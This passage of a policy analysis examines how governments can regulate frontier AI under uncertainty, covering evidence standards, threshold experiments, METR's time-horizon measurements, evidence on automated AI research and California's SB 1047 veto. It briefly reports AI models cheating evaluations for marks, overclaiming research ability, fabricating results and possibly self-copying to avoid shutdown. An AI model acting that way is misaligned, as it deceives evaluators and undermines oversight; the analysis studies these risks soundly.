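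The financial comparison is fair. Tobacco companies paid for research on smoking, and AI companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen academics behind a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that it did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms. These ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The similar wording also proves little, because an honest scientist with too little data would ask for more. The quiz uses only old cases in which the danger turned out to be real, so it can't show how often the people asking for proof were right.

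The comparison with tobacco and oil is much weaker on the science. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Oil companies misled the public about climate change although their own internal reports had predicted severe harm. Both industries disputed findings that researchers had already made. Nobody has comparable findings about AI escaping human control, and scientists with no money at stake disagree about how likely it is. Some of the loudest warnings also come from AI companies, whereas tobacco companies did not warn people about cigarettes. The tobacco comparison works better for harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and fake sexual images of real people.

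The ozone layer is a better precedent for the rest. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it. The prediction led people to look for the damage. Warnings about runaway AI research also predict something that nobody has seen. An official who refused to pay for ozone measurements until someone proved that the ozone was disappearing would have delayed the measurements needed to prove it.

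### The case for strong evidence first

The seventeen academics, including Arvind Narayanan, wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", and that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also asked researchers to study marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. For example, restricting a chatbot achieves little if a would-be poisoner can find the same recipe in a library.

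The worry about mistakes was justified, because laws are hard to change and companies build their procedures around them. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both singled out models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence for the thresholds. Since then, developers have made a lot of progress by letting models compute for longer while they answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A legislature that had banned every model above the threshold might have banned the wrong ones. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor guide to danger, but reply that this does little damage when the threshold only decides who has to register.

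Marginal risk is harder to use as a legal standard than it sounds, because researchers can compare today's chatbot with a search engine but can't run the comparison on a model that doesn't exist yet. An official who insists on this comparison before passing any law will always be regulating models that are already out. Some people want that order, including Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only after they understand AI's marginal risks.

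Bommasani and colleagues recommended action in the meantime. They wanted more transparency, possibly with a register of powerful models, and an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a blueprint setting out which policy responses should follow particular conditions, such as a new capability or a proven harm. Casper and colleagues called the milestones towards this blueprint "unworkably vague". The first was a taxonomy of AI risks, and they pointed out that a detailed one already existed.

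By July 2025 much of this disagreement had disappeared. All seventeen academics, now joined by three others, were urging governments to speed up the production of evidence. They wanted officials to encourage testing before release, collect reports of harm and make large companies publish more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who look in good faith for weaknesses in a model, because companies can currently ban or sue them for it. They acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, and this time they listed their own business ties. Neither group thinks governments should simply wait, though the two may still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies do.

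### Waiting in good faith

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to help officials with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani both belonged to the writing group, so people on either side of the earlier argument can evidently accept this description of the problem.

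The safety report makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for governments to accept, since more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated its advisers. But while the report warns officials that they could act too early or too late, it leaves them the harder task of working out which mistake would be worse in a given case.

She could also delay for years in good faith. Suppose that a measure costs 8 and would prevent a loss of 20, as in the earlier invented example, and that the loss has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. Waiting a year therefore adds an expected loss of 1. A study is due next year, and she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it will show the measure to be unnecessary. That would save her 8, so waiting for the study is worth 2 on average, and on these figures she is right to wait. The study turns out to be inconclusive,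 but another is due the following year, so she repeats the calculation and waits again. After ten years of this, there is a 40 percent chance that the loss has already happened.

She kept believing that the next study had a 25 percent chance of settling the matter, when a run of inconclusive studies should have lowered her estimate. Once that chance falls below 12.5 percent, waiting is no longer worthwhile. She could have guarded against this mistake by deciding at the start what she would do if the evidence was still unclear on a certain date.

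Politics makes it more tempting to wait, because companies will complain about an unnecessary rule as soon as it takes effect, but hardly anyone notices a missing rule until something goes wrong.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Uncertainty can also stop people from acting together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this with 400 students at a German university, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, and the first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. They then made their contributions without seeing anyone else's.

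Other groups played with an unknown loss, an unknown threshold or both. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown amounts after everyone had contributed.

| What the group didn't know | Average chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing was hidden | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 77 | 0 of 10 |
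| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the point at which the disaster would start contributed roughly half as much, even though they proposed higher targets than the other students. Most of them then gave less than they had pledged. Not knowing how bad the disaster would be made no real difference to contributions.

Their incentives explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have given 15 chips each, the last student loses €15 unless he gives 15 chips too, so he gives them. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The student who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays him, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten students together, so the group would gain if everyone kept buying, even though each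 student does better by stopping.

The same reasoning shows how precise the information has to be. An expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer if:

€15 ÷ width of the range + €0.05 > €1

The range therefore has to be narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested several ranges and found a sharp change near this point. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four groups in ten guaranteed that they would avoid the loss and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance, but when it was between 140 and 160, no group avoided it. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the real climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero to change what countries do, and that this will never happen.

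The effect is weaker when people can watch each other over time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90 percent with a known threshold and 42 percent with an unknown one. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range where the threshold might lie. A precise warning raised their chance to 61 percent, though with only ten groups in each condition, this increase was not statistically significant. Groups that received a vague warning remained at 38 percent. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Telling people that a dangerous threshold exists may therefore still do some good,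 even when its location is uncertain.

These results matter most for countries or companies that would have to hold back together. If nobody knows which capability would be disastrous, each can hope that its own next model will be harmless. The results matter much less for a single government deciding whether to pay for an AI testing institute, because it would keep many of the benefits. The students also knew that a threshold existed and that every value in the range was equally likely, while people disagree about whether AI has such a threshold and where it is likely to be. Finally, the students were uncertain about where the danger lay, whereas an official can know exactly which capability she fears without knowing how fast AI is moving.

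Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives, as the Montreal Protocol did when it restricted trade with countries that had not joined the effort to protect the ozone layer. Governments could similarly agree on an exact limit for AI, perhaps one of IFP's suggested capability thresholds. The real danger may start somewhere else, and officials shouldn't pretend to know where. Governments would also have to agree on a penalty, because crossing the limit may cause no immediate harm.

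### Does the charge fit CSET?

CSET's workshop report calls for governments to prepare now, and doesn't ask for strong proof before they act. Besides the measures already described, it recommends "break-glass plans" for a sudden jump in AI's capabilities. CSET's doubts about data are an argument against waiting. The official put off her decision every year because she expected the next study to settle it, but CSET warns that new data may not do so.

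An official who would prefer to wait can still use the same text to justify waiting. Her aide might write a memo saying that experts disagree about how far AI research will be automated, that new data may not resolve this, that a group of specialists did not settle on strong recommendations, and that more work is needed. CSET's report supports all four statements. The memo would misrepresent the report by leaving out its call to prepare, but the aide would have had trouble turning that call into instructions, because the report doesn't rank its options or set deadlines, and it describes one of them as something that governments "may wish to consider".

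Some of this is unavoidable in a workshop report, because CSET couldn't honestly report a consensus its guests hadn't reached. But uncertainty doesn't force advisers to be vague. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the workshop report, was also a lead author of IFP's August 2026 report. He and his co-authors there were unsure about the pace of progress too, but they still named agencies and budgets. CSET could have added its own staff's ranking, separate from the guests' views, or said which measures should come first if officials had only a year. So the charge misstates what CSET believes, but is a reasonable complaint about how usable its advice is.

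### Rules that would produce the evidence

Both CSET and Casper and colleagues favour evidence-seeking policy, meaning rules whose first purpose is to produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for such rules. None depends on a particular risk, so officials who fear different things could support the same ones. Five of them show how much the two lists overlap:

| Objective | What officials would learn | Closest idea in the workshop report |
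|---|---|---|
| Register frontier models, including unreleased ones | Which models exist and who has them | Disclose the gap between internal and released models |
| Document computing power and its location | Who could train or run very large systems | Disclose how companies divide their research spending |
| Protect and reward whistleblowers | What companies leave out of their reports | Protect staff who report alarming but legal research |
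| Require independent risk assessments | Whether a company's own tests can be trusted | Establish oversight of models used internally |
| Report serious incidents promptly | How systems fail in use | None |

CSET goes further on whistleblowers, since the longer list's objective covers only people who report that a company has broken the rules. Casper and colleagues go further on documents and would let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors, so that unusually poor records would put a firm at greater risk in a lawsuit. This is meant to reverse the incentive to write nothing down. In February 2025, before the American state laws passed, they compared seven jurisdictions and found that none had adopted this idea. They credited the EU with fully meeting nine of the 15 objectives and the United States with one, a government AI institute.

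Casper and colleagues also respond to companies that find the duties too burdensome, pointing out that the leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. They answer the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. The second answer is good in principle, but a company that expects the information to be embarrassing has a reason to fight the reporting rule too, so even modest rules may be hard to pass.

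A reporting rule can also achieve very little once it is law. Miles Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, complains that nothing really requires frontier companies to have a good safety policy, because they only need to publish one. *Best practices already exist* argues more hopefully that people would learn whether safety measures are enough by carrying them out. Proper incident reports, for instance, could show when the present methods start to fail. But a government that collects these reports without paying anyone to analyse them is still waiting.

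Most of the 15 objectives are about risks and safety practices. None directly addresses how much faster AI research has become, so a government could adopt the whole list and still not know. CSET similarly says that the first transparency rules in California and the EU do little to show how far companies have automated their research.

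## Can better measurement settle the disagreement?

When CSET's guests met in July 2025, most of the evidence about automated AI research came from anecdotes and a handful of public tests. Officials now have much more evidence. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of the research its AI agents do, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and Epoch AI tried to get the leading models to do its staff's work. CSET had warned that new data might not settle the disagreement between people who expect runaway progress and people who expect a plateau. These results are the first good chance to test that warning.

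### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known number in the dispute is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluators get it:

1. **Time some people.** METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.
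2. **Run the model.** The model gets tools and six attempts at each task. Staff then check whether it cheated, for example by finding a way to get the marks without doing the work.
3. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. **Find the halfway point.** The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

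Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1 (an invented value), the model succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks, 80 percent of the time on tasks of nearly seven hours, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR publishes the 50 and 80 percent horizons but not the 99 percent one. Measuring that would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could make the result badly wrong.

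The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average, and its chance on individual tasks varies. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, as a new employee would be, so someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

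### From 27 hours to four months

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025.

An official can turn this into a date by counting the doublings between the present horizon and the one she cares about:

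months to wait = log₂(target ÷ present horizon) × months per doubling

One person works about 670 hours in four months, which is 25 times 27 hours, or about 4.6 doublings. Those doublings would take 17 months at the present rate, or 32 months at the slower rate of one every seven months that METR (2026) estimated for 2019 to 2025.

| Task length | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
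|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Four months (670 hours) | 4.6 | 17 months | 32 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

So AI might manage four-month tasks by the spring of 2028 or the summer of 2029. Both dates are for a 50 percent success rate, which is lower than the reliability CSET asks for. On the invented curve above, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, so reaching 80 percent on these tasks would take two more doublings, or another 7 to 14 months.

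Extending the trend has worked well over short periods. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new Anthropic model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast. The figure comes from different tasks, so the match is less impressive than it looks, but an official who planned around her forecast would have done fine.

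### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Cotra also warned readers not to take the 12 hours literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the present rate. METR had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 collection took people eight hours or more, and the times for many of the long ones were estimates. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

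Fitting the curve also requires tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, METR can tell that the horizon is long but not how long, and small chance differences in its results change the estimate a great deal. In April, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that some of the apparent acceleration might therefore be a statistical artifact.

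METR added longer tasks in November, which helps, but this gets expensive. If three people each did one 670-hour task, METR would have to pay for a full year of work to get a single point on its chart. Each person would also need four months to finish, and the horizon would have doubled again by then.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If an error of that size stayed the same, however, it would move a predicted date by only about four months at the present rate. Officials can therefore trust the growth rate more than the horizons themselves, and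 the growth rate matters more for predicting a date some years away.

The other check, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), is less reassuring. It analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The dates in the table assume that difficulty neither levels off again nor rises unusually fast between 27 and 670 hours, but nobody knows whether that is true.

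### Messy work

Someone who expects an explosion would predict the steady rise in time horizons. Sceptics reply that METR's tasks are much tidier than most work, and METR agrees. Its original study found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

Epoch AI tested this on its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would a colleague's. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were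 roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models in the November test met the standard for an employee on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings.

This looks more like the bottleneck, in which AI does much of the job and people have to do the rest. Someone who expects an explosion would point to the rise from 65 to 82 percent between one version of Claude and the next. Whether the test shows rapid progress or none depends on the measure, because the average mark rose quickly while the number of tasks done to an employee's standard stayed at zero. Since a model that does 95 percent of a job properly still fails it, that number could stay at zero for another year and then jump.

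Hong and colleagues gave three reasons why benchmarks make AI look better at real work than it is. Test designers often choose tasks to compare new models with older ones, not with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), Laura Weidinger, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues treat this as a problem of validity, or whether a test measures what people use it to measure. They want tests that track how systems perform in the real world, as tests of cars and medicines have to. CSET's 2025 explainer on safety evaluations similarly distinguishes testing a model by itself from testing what it enables people to do in a particular setting.

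A programming score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. METR's figure of 27 hours is good evidence that a company can give its AI a well-defined job that would take a person three days, but poor evidence that AI can run a research project, because running a project includes defining the jobs.

### Coming up with ideas

CSET knew of no benchmark for research ideas or for strategy, the two hardest kinds of research work on its list. Several small tests now exist, and AI has done badly on all of them.

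Owen and Bye (2026) answered the question in their title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." They tested whether AI agents could invent something as useful as a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The technique trains an AI to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best effort achieved only 15 percent of the human researchers' improvement.

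Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried what they call a shadow evaluation, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* article. They gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. One project was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The researchers who wrote the papers gave one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

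The system was good at the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, reviewed the literature competently and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing credit unused. Some other researchers blamed the software around the model and thought tighter controls would solve part of the problem. Believers in fast progress made the same argument when models were clumsy with a mouse. Kapoor's team is improving the software and testing again, which may soon show whether it was to blame.

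METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction is good.

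This evidence slightly favours the bottleneck or the expanding pie over the explosion. The tests cover only a handful of projects, and people who expect an explosion also expect ideas to come last. The two sides would disagree about later results, such as whether the 15 percent will have risen to 30 or 90 percent a year from now. An official could ask both sides today to forecast that figure.

### What the companies have disclosed

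Outsiders still depend on what companies choose to release, but two companies now release more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also said that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in code and experiments.

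A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, included data on how researchers spend their time and how much they use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported some of its figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An AI intern that can do some jobs lasting days under a person's direction evidently still fails at more than half of these two-to-four-hour tasks when working alone.

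In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) used these disclosures and similar ones from Google to argue against forecasts based on METR's chart. He compared the task length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time inside each company with the length that METR's trend would imply. For the same models, the METR-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models as of 1 September, he calculated that METR's trend implied a task length of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

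A system can have a time horizon of twelve minutes and still finish 46 percent of tasks that last two to four hours, if its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. An official should always ask what success rate a time horizon is based on.

Naam's comparison depends on converting benchmark scores into time horizons, and his critics say the conversion may be poor. They also suggest that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks the agents failed may have been impossible. A modest conversion error can't explain such a large gap, but whether the gap is growing matters more than its size.

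Suppose that AI succeeds half the time on 27-hour test tasks but only on 2.7-hour tasks in real research. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the present rate. If the gap stays tenfold, real research lags the tests by a year, and everything that believers in an explosion predict still happens, but that much later. If the gap keeps growing, AI is improving faster at tests than at research, as the bottleneck and expanding-pie arguments both imply. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company can't settle the matter, but the two sides should expect different results from this measurement, and OpenAI could publish it every quarter.

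Some other company figures are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly. CSET rated researchers' impressions highly but warned that they can mislead, and the warning now looks more important than the rating.

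Counts of code are ambiguous too. If writing code takes half of programmers' time and each piece of code still needs as much other work, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding could at most double the amount of code they use. A company that reports a much larger increase must either have found a way around this limit or be producing code that contributes little. Thomas Kwa of METR has used this kind of model to estimate how much faster Anthropic's research has become, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

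*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment by METR in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used one task with an easily measured result, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But random assignment avoids the guesswork of staff surveys, and a company could repeat the experiment on its own research.

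### Is AI speeding up AI?

In August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking and Epoch's still gave conflicting evidence on whether AI progress had accelerated. Three months later, officials had a much more direct answer about one company. Anthropic gave METR access to its staff and to its data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's AI had been improving since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

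Many readers took this to mean that AI had doubled the pace of research, which is a slightly stronger claim. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI caused between half and all of the increase, then the pace without AI would have been between 1 and 1.5. AI would then have multiplied it by between 1.3 and 2.

Even so, the finding rules out some views. Under Amdahl's law, research can't go twice as fast unless AI has taken over work that used to fill at least half the time. Tom Davidson, who helped write Forethought's paper on the software explosion, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a doubling without a serious shortage of chips for experiments refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not the more plausible claim that the shortage will come later. He moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion once it happens.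 An early fizzle also looks less likely than it did in 2025, though a later one remains possible.

Outsiders can't properly check the finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. A sceptic can reasonably say that data she can't see won't change her mind. METR can answer that it had the right to disclose when redactions mattered, and that it used this right. Officials with the legal power to see the full report wouldn't have to rely on either side's word.

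The findings also show why CSET wanted data on the gap between internal and released models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. With internal models included, the estimated pace is about 1.9 times the old rate. Even a short delay before release can matter. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released it. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow by more than a third in seven weeks. METR thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research.

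Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to any claim that progress has doubled. A thermometer has equal steps, so a rise of two degrees is twice a rise of one. No measure of AI capability works this way. Going from 80 to 90 percent on a test might take far more or far less improvement than going from 50 to 60, so whether a chart bends upwards can depend on the choice of scale. This is a good reason to prefer measures in ordinary units, which do have equal steps, although they don't measure capability in general. Examples are the hours that METR's participants saved and the computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard, which CSET suggests tracking.

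### How far evidence moves people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more formal version of this exercise in 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried that AI might destroy humanity and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and asked them to find the questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators such as METR would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

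That figure is an average over the possible answers, so it can be small even if one answer would have a large effect. In an invented example, if a finding had a 10 percent chance of occurring and would close half the gap, the expected change would also be 1 point. The participants were also arguing about the end of the century, which an official with a four-year budget can mostly ignore.

People have changed their near-term views much more. Ryan Greenblatt, who signed CSET's workshop report and is not sceptical about fast progress, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Kapoor, on the other hand, told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. So CSET was right that the two camps would remain despite new data, but the data has been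 very useful to anyone who needed to know how quickly AI research was speeding up in 2026.

### What outsiders still can't measure

More money would fix some of the remaining gaps, but only the companies can fill others.

| Question | Evidence in late 2026 | Who could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do long tasks with checkable answers? | Good up to about a day of human work, poor beyond that | METR, with money for more human timings |
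| Can AI do messy work to a professional standard? | A few tests by single organisations | Any employer willing to mark AI as it marks staff |
| Can AI produce good research ideas? | A handful of projects | Researchers with unpublished results to test against |
| How much faster is a whole company's research? | One heavily redacted assessment | The companies, or a government that can see their data |
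| How far ahead are internal models? | Known for some models at some companies | The companies |
| Do people keep finding new research work that AI can't do? | Very little | The companies, from records of how staff spend their time |

Only the evidence on long, checkable tasks is good enough to plan with, and even that will weaken as the tasks become too long for METR to time people doing them. The bottom row may matter most for telling the four pictures apart. The pie is expanding if, when AI takes over a task, researchers' hours move to jobs that didn't exist a year earlier rather than disappearing from the record. OpenAI has begun to publish data on where its researchers' time goes. Two or three years of such figures from several companies could show whether people are still needed, though if METR's trend holds, AI may be attempting four-month projects before the third year is over.

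## What officials did with the advice

Officials made their first decisions about frontier AI before most of these measurements existed. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked academics for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he signed a different bill in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, while Congress has so far produced only bills on these subjects. By the earlier test, officials were planning rather than deferring if they took a measure, set a trigger, or gave someone the duty and the money to find out what they didn't know.

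### The veto of SB 1047

According to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), the vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models and take precautions against catastrophic harm, and a new state board would have overseen the work.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August 2024 and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". The bill directed developers to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, and it made them liable for "critical harm" although no standard test could show whether a model was capable of it. She also argued that researchers had found little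 evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but plenty that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people.

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, sent Newsom a similar letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that the bill, which legislators had just amended, still lacked an "evidentiary basis".

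The lack of tests is a strong objection to liability, because an honest developer can't obey a rule if nobody knows how to check for the danger. Lofgren and Eshoo rightly didn't treat it as an objection to collecting information. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and they welcomed an amendment that required public reporting.

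Lofgren's request for further study would fail the test on its own, because she didn't say who should do the study, when it was due or what finding would change her mind. But federal agencies were already doing some of this work. She and Eshoo listed research programmes they had helped to create and fifteen committee hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't say who should do this analysis or what result would satisfy him. He also objected that the bill might give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models while smaller, specialised ones could become just as dangerous, and that it applied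 regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

Newsom looked partly to the federal government for the missing evidence, noting that the US AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance on national security risks. Ten weeks later the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, told a conference in New York that officials would find it difficult to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work", according to Insurance Journal (2024).

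Newsom's veto alone would count as deferral, but that same month he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to work out how California should govern AI. They had a definite task and help from scholars at their own institutions. This roughly meets the test, though Newsom didn't commit to acting on their answer.

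### What California did with the year

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) delivered a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. They told officials that experts disagreed about whether AI capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was some evidence for each view. Some experts thought the gravest risks were decades away, while others thought AI could harm society on a large scale within months.

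This is close to what CSET tells officials, and the report didn't treat it as a reason to wait. It recommended "evidence-generating" policy, under which companies would publish more about their systems, outsiders would test them, and someone would collect reports of harm. It also said officials can use simulations, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as evidence, as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage.

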